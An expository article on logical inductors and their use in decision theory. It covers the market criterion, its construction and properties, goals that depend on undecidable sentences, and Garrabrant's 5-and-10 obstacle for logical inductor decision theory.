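# Choosing actions with the prices of a logical inductor

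## Logical inductors and the expected utilities they supply

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among actions when it does not know how they will turn out. Its standard rule is to maximise expected utility. For each action, the agent takes a number for how good each possible outcome is, weights it by the probability of that outcome under the action, and adds up the results. It then takes the action with the highest total. One possible source of these probabilities is a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and improves them as proofs arrive. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) defined logical inductors and gave an algorithm that meets the definition. Researchers in agent foundations, the mathematical theory of idealised agents, have since tried to build decision rules that use them.

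They wanted a new source because ordinary probability theory makes an assumption that no real agent meets. If A logically implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If φ is true, it is a theorem of arithmetic, and every statement implies a theorem, so "1+1=2" implies φ. An agent that obeys the laws of probability must then be as sure of φ as it is that 1+1=2. If φ is false, the agent must give it probability zero. So an agent that has not worked out the digit cannot be uncertain about φ without breaking these laws. Philosophers call the assumption logical omniscience, and Garrabrant and colleagues trace the complaint back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950.

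People do hold probabilities of the forbidden kind. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, points out that most of us would assign a probability of about 1/10 to each possible value of the 10^100th digit of π, although nothing about that digit is random. Enough thinking would settle its value, unlike the result of an unseen coin toss.

The assumption of logical omniscience is unrealistic, and it also creates a problem for a theory of choice. If an agent is a computer program that knows its own code, its action is a mathematical fact, the output of a known computation. So is any payoff that depends on another program's forecast of that action. A logically omniscient agent would already know which action it was going to take, and comparing that action with the alternatives would mean comparing a certainty with several contradictions. To deliberate, an agent that knows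 its own code needs probabilities for things it could in principle deduce.

### Prices that no efficient trader can beat

The usual argument for the laws of probability is that an agent that breaks them will accept a set of bets, called a Dutch book, that loses money however the world turns out. Taken literally, this argument sets too strict a standard, because a bookmaker who knows one theorem the agent doesn't can take its money. Garrabrant and colleagues keep the betting argument but limit the bookmaker's power.

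A logical inductor can be described as a reasoner in a market with one share for each sentence φ of a formal language, such as the language of Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. The share is worth one dollar if φ is true and nothing if it is false. On each day n, the reasoner posts its probability for φ as a price P_n(φ) between 0 and 1, at which it will both buy and sell.

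A deductive process supplies the sentences proved so far. It is a sequence D_1, D_2, D_3, ... of finite sets of sentences, each containing the one before. For example, D_n could be the set of all theorems of PA with proofs of at most n characters. A world assigns true or false to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if it treats "and", "or" and "not" correctly and makes everything in D_n true. The sentences true in a plausible world may still contradict one another if the theorems that expose the contradiction are not yet in D_n. As more theorems are added, some worlds stop being plausible.

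On day n, a trader has computing time polynomial in n to output a trading strategy, a rule that turns the history of prices, including that day's, into orders to buy or sell. The rule must be continuous, so that a tiny change in a price produces only a tiny change in the order. It doesn't have to use any information about what the sentences mean. For example, it can compare the price of φ with the price of "not not φ", then buy the one with the lower price and sell the other, in amounts proportional to the gap.

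On any day, the value of a trader's holdings in a plausible world is its cash plus a dollar for every share it holds of a sentence true in that world, with shares it has sold counted as debts. A trader exploits the market if these values, across all days and all worlds plausible on each day, are bounded below but not above. Suppose the price of "1+1=2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. Until the proof reaches the list, the trader has lost 50 cents a share in some plausible worlds. After that, each share is worth a dollar in every plausible world, so the trader's profit grows by 50 cents a day without limit.

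A trader can exploit the market even if none of its shares ever pays out. Suppose the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but prove neither φ nor ψ alone. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents each and ten of ψ at 30 cents each, for a total of five dollars. Once "φ or ψ" is on the list of proved sentences, these shares are together worth at least ten dollars in every plausible world. If the prices don't change, the trader can repeat the purchase forever.

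A logical inductor is any computable sequence of prices that meets the logical induction criterion, which is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a short account of the work, states the criterion as a ban on unbounded profits for polynomial-time strategies with finite risk tolerance. The reasoner may still lose money to clever traders, as long as the losses are bounded.

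### Building an inductor

The reasoner has to choose today's prices so that traders' orders earn nothing, even though the traders see those prices before they order. Such prices exist because the orders depend continuously on the prices.

With a single trader, a continuous map takes a list of prices, adds to each price the number of shares the trader would buy at those prices (negative if it would sell), and cuts the result off at 0 and 1. The map sends a finite-dimensional cube into itself, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader either places no order for a sentence, buys it for a dollar, or sells it for nothing, and none of these can make money in any world. The algorithm searches rational prices by brute force until it finds a list close enough to the fixed point that the trader gains at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n, and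 so at most one dollar over all days.

To deal with every trader at once, the construction merges them into one.

1. It enumerates all efficient traders by pairing every program with every polynomial time limit.
2. For each trader k and each whole number b, it makes a copy whose orders shrink whenever they could push its losses past b dollars in some plausible world.
3. It adds up all the copies, giving the copy with index k and budget b the weight 2^(−k−b).

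The weights limit the combined firm's total loss to two dollars. If an efficient trader could exploit the market, one of its budgeted copies could too, and the firm would receive a fixed fraction of that copy's unlimited gains, minus at most two dollars. But the algorithm sets prices that keep the firm from ever making more than a dollar. Therefore, no efficient trader can exploit the market.

The resulting algorithm is computable but extremely slow. Garrabrant and colleagues compare it to Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of predicting data that weighs every computable hypothesis, and they do not intend either one for practical use. They also say explicitly that the algorithm does not make decisions. It supplies probabilities, and how to use them to choose actions is a separate problem.

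### What the prices get right

Nearly all proofs about logical inductors work by showing that if the prices lacked some good property, a trader could exploit this to make unlimited profits, which the definition of a logical inductor rules out. Convergence is the simplest case. If the price of φ kept falling below one value and rising above a higher one, a trader that never holds more than one share could keep buying at the low points and selling at the high points forever. So for every sentence φ, the price P_n(φ) approaches a limit, the limiting credence P_∞(φ).

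The limiting credences are coherent. Theorems get 1, refutable sentences get 0, and if the axioms rule out φ and ψ both being true, the limiting credence of "φ or ψ" is the sum of the limiting credences of φ and ψ. So P_∞ is a probability distribution over the complete, consistent theories that extend the axioms. Undecidable sentences, which the axioms neither prove nor refute, get limiting credences strictly between 0 and 1.

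A program could eventually price every theorem at 1 by starting every sentence at 0 and raising it to 1 when its proof turned up. That program would not be coherent, because it would leave an undecidable sentence and its negation both at 0 for ever, but an earlier algorithm, which Abram Demski published in 2012, does reach full coherence in the limit. Logical inductors are interesting for their speed. Let φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, ... be theorems that a program can write down in polynomial time, however long their proofs are. Then P_n(φ_n) tends to 1. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a very slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although no single proof covers all inputs. Each sentence "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" can be proved by running the program, but that proof may not turn up until long after day n. For large enough n, the sentence's price is still near 1 by day n. The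 prices of the three separate outcomes also come to sum to about 1, even while the actual output is unknown.

When a sequence of sentences has no pattern that an efficient trader could use, the prices approach the frequency with which the sentences are true. For example, the Ackermann function Ack(n,n) grows so fast that nobody could compute the digit of π at position Ack(n,n) for any but the smallest n. If those digits are as hard to predict as they look, the price of "this digit is a 7" tends to 10 percent along the sequence. In the discussion beneath Yuan's article, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the inventors of logical inductors, explained that if two sequences of hard sentences usually agree in truth value, the inductor prices them nearly alike, except where different prices predict better.

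The inductor's prices are guaranteed to be calibrated only under certain conditions. Suppose it prices the nth sentence of an efficiently generated, decidable sequence on day n. Among the sentences it prices at about 80 percent, the proportion that are true converges to about 80 percent if it converges at all. It may not converge. For example, the sentences might come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, with one unpredictable digit determining the truth of every sentence in a block. A price of one half is then right for each sentence considered alone, but after a long run of true sentences the inductor's record looks badly calibrated. The average gap between price and truth is guaranteed to go to zero only if the sentences are spaced widely enough that an efficient trader can find out whether each one is true before the inductor has to price the next. This condition matters for an agent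 because its choices partly determine what feedback it gets.

### A coin made from a price

Because the market is computable, its prices are mathematical facts that sentences can refer to. Given a number p between 0 and 1, the diagonal lemma (Gödel's technique for building self-referential sentences) provides, for each day n, a sentence χ_n that is provably equivalent to "the price of χ_n on day n is below p". This resembles the liar paradox. If the price is below p, χ_n is true and buyers profit, but if the price is p or more, χ_n is false and sellers profit.

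If a trader could switch abruptly from buying to selling at p, the market would have no stable price. A continuous trader must pass through a price at which it neither buys nor sells, and the market settles there. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that P_n(χ_n) tends to p. The price gets so close to p that traders cannot determine whether it is above or below p.

An agent can use this as a coin. It reads the exact price of χ_n and treats a price below p as heads. The process is deterministic, so rerunning the program would give the same result. But if an efficient strategy could pick out days on which heads came up reliably more often than p, it could buy on those days and profit without limit, which the criterion forbids. For arbitrary days, the theorem guarantees only that the frequency of heads keeps returning close to p, not that it stays there. On days spaced far enough apart for the feedback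 condition to hold, the frequency converges to p. An agent that wants to do something on one occasion in a hundred, in a way its own traders cannot foresee, can therefore set p to 0.01 without needing an outside source of randomness.

Proofs offer no such halfway house between yes and no, and a theorem of Martin Löb's limits what a formal theory can conclude about its own proofs. If PA, or any similar theory, proves that φ is true provided φ is provable, then the theory proves φ. Writing □φ for "the theory proves φ" and ⊢ for what the theory does prove:

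if ⊢ □φ → φ, then ⊢ φ.

By Löb's theorem, a consistent theory cannot prove, for every sentence, that the sentence is true if the theory proves it. It would have to prove this for "0=1" too, and would then prove that 0=1. A logical inductor has a graded form of self-trust. Today's price for a sentence is approximately today's expectation of its price on a given later day, and the probability of φ, given that φ's later price will exceed p, is roughly at least p. But the deductive process that feeds the inductor still consists of proofs, so Löb's theorem still governs which theorems about an agent's own choices can appear on its list.

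### From prices to expected utilities

An agent needs the expected size of a payoff as well as the probability of a sentence. Let X be a logically uncertain variable, meaning a number that a formula provably pins down but whose value the inductor may not know, such as the output of a long computation. Suppose X lies between 0 and 1; any bounded utility can be shifted and rescaled to fit. The expectation of X on day n is the average of n prices:

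E_n(X) = (1/n) × [P_n("X > 0") + P_n("X > 1/n") + … + P_n("X > (n−1)/n")].

This average of prices follows the standard identity that the mean of a random quantity between 0 and 1 equals the area under the curve giving its chance of exceeding each level. The average cannot leave that range. The more familiar method, which splits the range into intervals and multiplies each value by the price of its interval, could give a total above 1. On an early day, the inductor's prices may not yet reflect that X has only one value, so several intervals might have high prices at once. The grid loses some accuracy by rounding a known value up to the next multiple of 1/n, but the error shrinks as the days pass.

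In the long run, these expectations converge, the expectation of a weighted sum approaches the weighted sum of the expectations, and the expectation of a variable that is 1 if φ holds and 0 otherwise approaches the price of φ.

For what would follow if some sentence ψ were true, the inductor has conditional prices:

P_n(φ | ψ) = P_n("φ and ψ") / P_n(ψ).

The definition caps this ratio at 1 because the raw ratio can be larger. An inductor that has not yet learned how "and" works for these two sentences might price "φ and ψ" at 0.12 and ψ at 0.01, which gives a ratio of 12. When the price of ψ is zero, the definition sets the conditional price to 1. Even with these adjustments, the conditional prices form a logical inductor whose axioms include ψ. The conditional expectation E_n(X | ψ) is the same average as before, with each price replaced by the corresponding conditional price.

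Suppose that on day 100 an agent can take either a sure payment of 0.25 or a gamble on one of the remote digits of π described above. The gamble pays 1 if the digit is a 7, 0.5 if it is an 8 or a 9, and nothing otherwise. Suppose also that the inductor prices each of the ten possible digits at 0.1 and that its other prices are consistent with these. The formula then averages a hundred prices, each for the claim that the payoff exceeds a given threshold. For the fifty thresholds from 0 to 0.49, the claim is true if the digit is 7, 8 or 9, so its price is 0.3. For the fifty from 0.5 to 0.99, it is true only if the digit is 7, so its price is 0.1. The average is 0.2, so the agent should take the sure payment.

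The sentence saying that the digit is odd has a price of 0.5. Conditional on that sentence, the lower thresholds have a price of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, because the digits 7 and 9 clear them, and the upper thresholds have a price of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, because only 7 does. The conditional expectation is 0.3, so a proof that the digit is odd would change the right choice without the agent having observed anything. If the digit is even, the conditional expectation is 0.1. An agent that could count on learning the parity before choosing would expect 0.3 half the time and 0.25 the other half, or 0.275 on average, so the proof would be worth up to 0.025 to it. A logical inductor can't act on this, because the deductive process lists theorems in its own order and nothing in the algorithm steers it towards the one that would settle a decision.

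In the example the two payoffs were separate numbers, each well defined whatever the agent did. Usually there is one utility, U, which depends on the agent's action, and the market also prices statements about that action. The obvious proposal is to compare E_n(U | "the agent takes action a") across the available actions, though these estimates deserve little trust for actions the agent is nearly sure not to take. This is the comparison used in evidential decision theory, which ranks an action by how good the agent would expect things to be on learning that it had taken that action. Causal decision theory ranks an action by the results that taking it would bring about, holding fixed whatever the action does not influence. Conditional prices give the evidential quantity directly, but a causal agent would need a further account of which mathematical facts its action influences.

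### Nothing is promised about any single day

All of this holds in the limit. The sensible prices on day 100 in the digit example had to be assumed, because no theorem guarantees them. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if two markets differ on only finitely many days, then either both are logical inductors or neither is. A logical inductor would therefore still be one if every price on the 23rd day were changed to zero. This is because exploitation means unlimited profit, and a finite stretch of bad prices gives any one trader only a limited sum. The result is awkward for an agent that faces a single important decision, because the criterion allows any prices on the day of that decision.

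The agent also cannot simply wait until the prices have become good. Suppose a computable rule gave, for each sentence φ and each margin of error, a day after which the price of φ would stay within that margin of 1 if φ were a theorem. We could then decide whether any sentence φ has a proof by running two searches in parallel, one for a proof of φ and the other for a day, after the rule's deadline for some margin, on which the price is at least that margin below 1. If φ has no proof, its price converges to a value below 1, so the second search would succeed. But no procedure can decide provability in a consistent theory as strong as PA, so no such rule exists. A guarantee that rests on the criterion alone must therefore concern an infinite sequence of decisions, and it can only ensure that choices are good from some day onward, with no general method of computing that day.

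## Stating a goal that depends on a sentence no proof settles

An agent that makes a long series of decisions can improve only if its prices respond to the results of earlier ones. How much information the traders get about those results depends on the goal. A program may be able to compute the payoff of each choice before the next one, or only long afterwards. If the payoff depends on an undecidable sentence, no computation ever produces it.

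Suppose the agent bets on one remote digit of π at a time, and makes each new bet only after a program has had time to compute the previous digit. By then, traders who misjudged the previous bet have lost money on it. Garrabrant and colleagues extend their result about widely spaced sentences to such payoffs, showing that the average gap between expected and actual payoff goes to zero. The same holds for the average over any infinite subset of the bets that an efficient rule picks out. The agent therefore can't keep overvaluing the bets that look best to it.

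Now suppose the agent bets every day, and the result of day n's bet arrives on day 2^n. On day 1,000, the first nine bets have been settled and the other 991 are still open. A trader with limited risk tolerance can't stake much in the meantime, because the possible loss on every open bet counts toward its limit. The guarantee is therefore weaker. The average gap between expected and actual payoff keeps returning close to zero, but it may drift away in between. The expectation of any single payoff still converges to the right value.

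The consistency of Peano arithmetic (PA) is an example of a sentence whose payoff never arrives. Let φ be the sentence that no proof from the axioms of PA ends in a contradiction such as 0=1. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA cannot prove φ if PA is consistent. PA doesn't refute φ either, because its theorems are true of the ordinary whole numbers and the negation of φ is false of them. If the deductive process lists the theorems of PA, neither φ nor its negation will ever appear.

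The payoff "1 if φ is true, 0 otherwise" is still a logically uncertain variable, because PA can prove that it has exactly one value without proving which. Its expectation still approaches the price of φ. But both results about average gaps assume that the axioms determine the payoff, so neither applies here. A share of φ never pays out a dollar or becomes worthless, so a trader who buys one can profit only by selling it back to the market at a higher price, or by trading φ against related sentences that the market has priced inconsistently with it.

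No algorithm can sort goals into these kinds in advance. If one could recognise undecidable sentences, it could settle every other sentence by searching for a proof and a refutation in parallel, and so decide provability, which no algorithm can do. The classification also depends on the axioms. Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZFC), the usual foundation for mathematics, proves that PA is consistent, so an inductor given the theorems of ZFC would bring the price of φ to 1. A goal about the consistency of ZFC would then lack feedback, assuming ZFC is consistent.

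### Why the price stops short of 0 and 1

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the limiting credence of an undecidable sentence φ lies strictly between 0 and 1 by using a trader that buys φ whenever its price falls low enough.

The trader starts with one dollar. It buys one share of φ when the price first falls below 1/2, another when the price falls below 1/4, another below 1/8, and so on. It spends less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 dollar in total, so it can never lose more than a dollar. If the price of φ tended to 0, it would fall below every threshold, and the trader would buy infinitely many shares. Because the axioms do not refute φ, on every day some plausible world makes φ true, and in that world each share is worth a dollar, even though no share will ever pay out. After k purchases, the trader's holdings are worth more than k − 1 dollars in that world. Its possible gains would therefore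 have no upper bound while its losses stayed below a dollar, which the logical induction criterion forbids. So the limiting credence of φ is above 0.

If the same trader buys "not φ" instead, it keeps the limiting credence of "not φ" above 0 whenever the axioms don't prove φ. The two limits sum to 1, so the limit for φ is then below 1. To keep its orders continuous, the trader orders a small fraction of a share when the price is just below the threshold and the rest as the price falls further.

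For PA, this means the market treats claims about proofs of bounded length differently from the general claim that PA is consistent. Let f be any computable function, however fast-growing. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price on day n of "no proof of a contradiction from PA has f(n) or fewer symbols" tends to 1, even if a computer could not check all those proofs until long after day n. A program that assumed consistency until it found a contradiction would manage this too, but it would also treat inconsistent theories as consistent for a very long time. A logical inductor avoids this when a program can efficiently write down the sequence of inconsistent theories. It prices the nth theory as inconsistent by about day n, even if the shortest contradictions are enormously long.

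Yet the limiting price of φ itself is below 1. PA proves each finite claim, but all of them together do not entail φ. PA's axioms are true of the ordinary whole numbers, called the standard model, and also of other structures, called non-standard models. These contain extra elements larger than every ordinary number, and in some of them an extra element counts as the code of a "proof" that 0=1. The theorems on the list do not rule out such a structure, so no amount of checking brings its probability to zero.

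The same split appears if we describe φ as a claim about a program that goes through the proofs of PA one at a time and halts if it finds a contradiction. The sentence φ is true if the program never halts. For any computable f, the price on day n of "this program halts within f(n) steps" tends to 0, but the price of "this program halts" tends to a positive number. A designer could avoid the problem by limiting the length of the proofs, so that the goal is met if no proof of fewer than 10^100 symbols gives a contradiction. The price of that sentence tends to 1, but it is weaker than φ, so the designer has changed the goal.

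### A lower bound that favours simple sentences

Garrabrant and colleagues also bound how close to 0 and 1 the limits can come. Let κ(φ) be the prefix complexity of φ. This is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs φ on some fixed universal computer whose programs are encoded so that none is the beginning of another. For each logical inductor there is a constant C > 0 such that, for every sentence φ that the axioms do not refute,

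P_∞(φ) ≥ C × 2^(−κ(φ)).

If the axioms do not prove φ, then P_∞(φ) is also at most 1 − C × 2^(−κ(φ)). Adding 20 bits to a sentence's shortest description makes its guaranteed minimum about a million times smaller.

To see why the bound holds, consider a trader that stakes 2^(−κ(φ)) dollars on each sentence φ. Because of how the programs are encoded, these stakes total at most one dollar. If the price of φ fell to C × 2^(−κ(φ)), the stake would buy 1/C shares, worth 1/C dollars wherever φ is true. If we could make C as small as we liked by choosing φ, the trader's possible gains would be unlimited. No program can compute κ(φ) exactly, but the trader can keep running programs and increase its stake in φ whenever it finds a shorter description of φ.

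A goal may depend on infinitely many undecidable sentences at once. For example, it might require that PA is consistent, that PA with φ added as an axiom is consistent, that PA with both φ and this second claim added is consistent, and so on. If the inductor treated these sentences as independent coin tosses, it would give probability zero to all of them being true. Garrabrant and colleagues rule this out for any list of sentences that a program can generate and that is consistent as a whole with the axioms. They prove that the limiting credence that the first n sentences are all true stays above some positive number that does not depend on n.

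The simplicity bound is not much help to an agent whose goal depends on one particular sentence φ. The constant C varies from one inductor to another, and the criterion sets no minimum for it, so the bound implies only that the limit of φ's price is not 0 or 1.

### What determines the limit

Coherence ties the limit for φ to the limits for other sentences. Let ψ be the sentence that PA remains consistent when φ is added as an axiom. Since ψ implies φ, the limit for ψ cannot exceed the limit for φ. Any sentence that PA proves equivalent to φ has the same limit as φ. These constraints relate prices to one another but do not fix the price of φ.

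Coherence allows a range of limiting prices for φ, and the one the market reaches depends on which traders have money. The standard construction weights each trader by its place in a list of programs, so a different list gives more weight to different opinions about φ. A designer can also choose the limit directly by adding one well-funded trader to the combined firm of traders against which the algorithm sets its prices.

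Suppose the designer wants the price of φ to settle at a, a rational number strictly between 0 and 1. On a day when the price is p, the new trader buys a − p shares of φ, or sells p − a shares if the price is above a. This trade gains (a − p)(1 − p) dollars if φ is true and loses (a − p)p dollars if φ is false, with a negative number reversing gain and loss. Weight the first case by a and the second by 1 − a, and the average gain is

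a(a − p)(1 − p) − (1 − a)(a − p)p = (a − p)².

The algorithm still chooses prices at which the whole firm never makes more than one dollar, and the firm's other members together never lose more than two. The new trader is therefore never more than three dollars ahead in any plausible world. Worlds where φ is true and worlds where it is false always remain plausible, so the weighted average is also at most three dollars. The sum of (a − p)² over all days is therefore at most 3, so the price converges to a.

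The result is still a logical inductor. With a = 0.6, for example, the new trader can't lose more than $2 in worlds where φ is true, or more than $4.50 in worlds where φ is false. A larger loss in one kind of world would require a gain of more than $3 in the other to keep the weighted average from going negative. The other traders in the firm can therefore gain at most $5.50 in total, and no efficient trader exploits the market.

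This construction does not depend on whether PA is consistent. The designer could also set a to 0.01, and the inductor would then price the inconsistency of PA at 99 percent in the limit, while pricing every specific finite search for a contradiction as almost certain to fail. The criterion allows this because whether φ is true in the standard model does not affect which theorems the deductive process lists.

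### Build or rest

Each day the agent chooses whether to build or rest. Building is worth 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false, while resting is worth 0.4 either way. The agent uses the price of φ as its estimate of the value of building, so it builds if that price is above 0.4 and otherwise rests.

If the inductor's price for φ converges to 0.6, it eventually stays above 0.4, and the agent builds every day from then on. If the designer produced this limit with the trader just described, the agent rests on at most 75 days in all, because each day of resting requires a price at least 0.2 below the target and adds at least 0.04 to a sum that can't exceed 3. If the limit is 0.3, the agent eventually rests every day.

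These two agents have the same goal, options and list of theorems, and both use prices that satisfy the criterion. Since PA is consistent, the agent that builds earns 1 a day and the agent that rests earns 0.4. The second agent forgoes 0.6 every day forever, and no theorem will ever raise its price for φ. The first agent does better by luck, because if the reward for building had depended on "not φ" instead, an inductor whose price for "not φ" converged to 0.6 would also have satisfied the criterion, and its agent would have built forever and earned nothing.

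A limit of exactly 0.4 does not determine the agent's behaviour. If the price approaches 0.4 from above, the agent eventually builds every day, and if it approaches from below, the agent eventually rests every day. The price might also cross 0.4 infinitely often. A designer can cause this by having the added trader aim for a price slightly above 0.4 on odd days and slightly below on even days, with orders large enough to outweigh everyone else's. If the swings shrink fast enough compared with the size of the others' orders, buying on the low days and selling on the high ones earns only a bounded total, and the market remains a logical inductor. The agent then alternates between building and resting for ever. The estimated values of the two options approach each other, so the agent loses less and less by its own prices. Judged by the truth of φ, each day of resting is still 0.6 worse than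 building.

### Averaging inductors and using the limit directly

If one inductor's price for φ tends to 0.6 and another's tends to 0.3, a designer might compromise by averaging their prices. The average price of φ would tend to 0.45, and the agent would build. But the average of two logical inductors is not always a logical inductor. *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* gives a counterexample, which answers a question Sam Eisenstat asked.

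The first market in the counterexample is an ordinary inductor. The test sentences are the self-referential ones used earlier to make a coin, where the nth sentence is true if its price in the first market is below 1/2 on day n. Their prices in that market tend to 1/2. The second market is built to resist exploitation by traders with much more computing time, enough to calculate the first market's prices and determine which sentences are true. Its prices approach 1 for the true sentences and 0 for the false ones, so the average of the two markets approaches 3/4 for true sentences and 1/4 for false ones. An ordinary trader can buy a share when the average is near 3/4 or sell one when it is near 1/4, wait for the proof, and make about 25 cents each time, without limit. Averaging would therefore replace one arbitrary limit for φ with another and also lose the protection against exploitation.

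A comment beneath the same post adds that each logical inductor is a computable sequence, so there are only countably many inductors and only countably many limits. Some real numbers between 0 and 1 therefore cannot be the limiting credence of φ, although the construction above shows that every rational number strictly between 0 and 1 can be.

The limiting credences of a logical inductor, used as the prices every day, are not themselves a logical inductor. Alex Appel, who posts as Diffractor, proved in *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* that no fixed assignment of prices to sentences satisfies the criterion when repeated unchanged every day. No program can compute the limiting credences exactly in general, but they would fail the criterion even if someone supplied them.

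The proof uses an infinite sequence of sentences for which the axioms leave every pattern of truth and falsehood possible. The first m sentences have 2^m possible patterns, exactly one of which is correct. The prices of these patterns must add up to 1, or a trader could profit, so at least one pattern costs at most 2^(−m). Each day, Appel's trader sells whatever it holds and spends one dollar on the next pattern in a list of all patterns. Because prices never change, it gets its dollar back every time and never has more than a dollar at risk. When it reaches a pattern priced at most 2^(−m), it buys at least 2^m shares, which are worth at least 2^m dollars if that pattern is correct. Always choosing the cheaper way to extend a pattern picks out a single world in which the peak value of the trader's holdings grows without limit.

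Appel's example of such a series was a tower of consistency statements. It doesn't quite work, because the stronger statements imply the weaker ones and so rule out some patterns. A reply to the post fixes this by using sentences that refer to themselves.

Appel takes the result to suggest that the criterion may be too strict, and proposes two ways to relax it. One is to count a trader as exploiting the market only if the set of worlds where it gains without limit has positive probability. The other is to require that the trader's wealth tend to infinity, since the trader in the proof is down a dollar most of the time and only occasionally far ahead. According to the reply, the second change would still exclude every constant assignment. For each n, a trader could spend 2^(−n) dollars on the claim that the first n sentences in some list are all true, with the list chosen so that this claim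 costs at most 2^(−n). The trader would buy at least one share each time and keep it, so its wealth would grow steadily in a world where the whole list is true. Either change would make exploitation harder and so admit more markets, so neither could narrow the range of limits that different inductors may give to φ.

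## Valuing actions the agent does not take

If a program can check the goal by the next day, the traders get quick feedback, but only about the action the agent took. To choose, the agent also needs a value for each action it will not take, and the results never test those values directly.

Under the simplest rule, proposed earlier, the agent takes the action a with the highest conditional expectation E_n(U | "the agent takes a"). Researchers call this rule logical inductor decision theory (LIDT), which usually includes some forced exploration.

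Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, tries the rule on the 5-and-10 problem, in which an agent that cares only about money can take either five dollars or ten. On day n, the agent A_n outputs 5 or 10, and its utility is U_n = A_n/10. Taking 5 is therefore worth 0.5, and taking 10 is worth 1. The agent's program is:

A_n = 5 if E_n(U_n | A_n = 5) > E_n(U_n | A_n = 10), and A_n = 10 otherwise.

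Garrabrant shows that with some logical inductors the agent settles on 5 and stays there, even though the problem has no chance events or opponent and ties go to 10.

### How one trader keeps the agent at 5

Garrabrant's example is the standard construction with one trader that starts with most of the wealth. It bets on what would follow from each action, and its orders hold the value of taking 5 at about 0.5 and the value of taking 10 near 0. Each day then goes like this:

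1. The agent compares 0.5 with roughly 0 and takes 5.
2. By the next day, the deductive process has computed A_n and U_n. The trader's bets about taking 5 were accurate, so it loses nothing on them.
3. Its bets about taking 10 applied only if the agent took 10, so they lapse.
4. The trader has as much money as before and places the same bets again.

If the deductive process takes longer than a day to produce a result, the trader can bet only on days far enough apart for each result to arrive before the next bet. The agent then goes wrong on infinitely many days instead of nearly all of them.

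The market sells only plain shares in sentences, but a trader can combine these into a conditional contract, a bet that lapses if its condition is not met. Hanson's *Conditional Markets* also starts from plain assets, such as one that pays a dollar if the government has moved its troops and there is a war, and uses them to compare the chance of war with and without the move.

Let ψ be "the agent takes 10" and let φ be "the agent's utility is above 0.5". Write q for the conditional price P_n("φ and ψ") / P_n(ψ). To bet on φ given ψ, a trader buys one share of "φ and ψ" and sells q shares of ψ. The cost is

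P_n("φ and ψ") − q × P_n(ψ) = 0.

If ψ is false, all of these shares are worthless, so the trader neither gains nor owes anything. If ψ is true, the trader gains 1 − q when φ is also true and loses q when φ is false.

The trader in Garrabrant's example takes the opposite side, because it bets against φ. Suppose the price of ψ is 2 cents and the price of "φ and ψ" is 1 cent, so that q is 0.5. The trader sells 100 shares of "φ and ψ" for a dollar and spends that dollar on 50 shares of ψ. The possible results are:

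| Result | Trader pays on "φ and ψ" | Trader collects on ψ | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes 5 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Agent takes 10, utility above 0.5 | $100 | $50 | −$50 |
| Agent takes 10, utility 0.5 or less | $0 | $50 | +$50 |

The middle row describes what would really happen if the agent took 10. Until the day's result arrives, the trader takes that loss in some plausible world, so it needs enough wealth to cover it. Once the list of theorems includes "A_n = 5", no such world remains and the trader can stake the same money again. Meanwhile, its orders push the price of "φ and ψ" down and the price of ψ up, which lowers the conditional price. The trader brings the value of taking 10 close to 0 by doing this for every threshold in the formula for expected utility.

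The trader must also keep the price of ψ above zero. If the price fell to zero, the definition would set every conditional price given ψ to 1, and the agent would take 10. To prevent this, the trader can offer on day n to buy a few shares of ψ at 2^(−n) dollars each, which costs it only a few dollars over all days. Its losses are therefore bounded, as are the gains of everyone else in the market, and the prices still satisfy the logical induction criterion.

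### Why the criterion permits the wrong value

All of the market's ordinary prices in this example are good. Since the agent keeps taking 5, the price of "A_n = 10" should tend to 0, as should the price of "A_n = 10 and U_n is above 0.5", and both do. But a conditional price is the ratio of two such prices, and two numbers that shrink to zero can have any ratio. For example, if the price of ψ is 1/n, the conditional price of φ given ψ is 1/n when the price of "φ and ψ" is 1/n², but 1 when that price is 1/n.

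Garrabrant and colleagues proved that conditional prices form a logical inductor, but the theorem does not help here, because it holds trivially when the axioms refute the condition. The axioms refute "A_n = 10" because the agent takes 5. From the day the refutation appears, no world is plausible, so there are only finitely many values to check for any trader's holdings. Those values have a maximum, so no trader can make unlimited profit, whatever the prices are.

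Garrabrant and colleagues list the general difficulty among their open questions. In 1993, a mathematician could reason sensibly about what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false, such as the existence of certain unusual elliptic curves. Now that the theorem has a proof, assuming it is false lets one prove anything, including that 1 = 2. A logical inductor may well have sensible conditional prices for such consequences before the theorem is proved, but Garrabrant and colleagues could not guarantee this.

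Giving every action some positive probability would avoid dividing by zero, but would not make the resulting values sensible. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an agent that is almost certain to take a poor action and would take the best one only if cosmic rays damaged its circuits. Given that it takes the best action, it has probably been damaged and would pay a large sum to be reset. The best action then looks bad because of what would have caused it, rather than what it would achieve.

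Economists met a similar problem in decision markets, where people bet on the results of each option and an organiser uses the prices to choose one. Bets on the rejected options lapse. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, gives the example of a manager who will hire one of two developers. The market gives developer A a 60 percent chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80 percent chance. An expert thinks the chances are 70 and 80 percent. If the expert reports honestly, the manager hires B and the expert earns nothing for correcting A's figure. The expert does better by pushing B's figure below 70 percent, so that the manager hires A and the correction pays.

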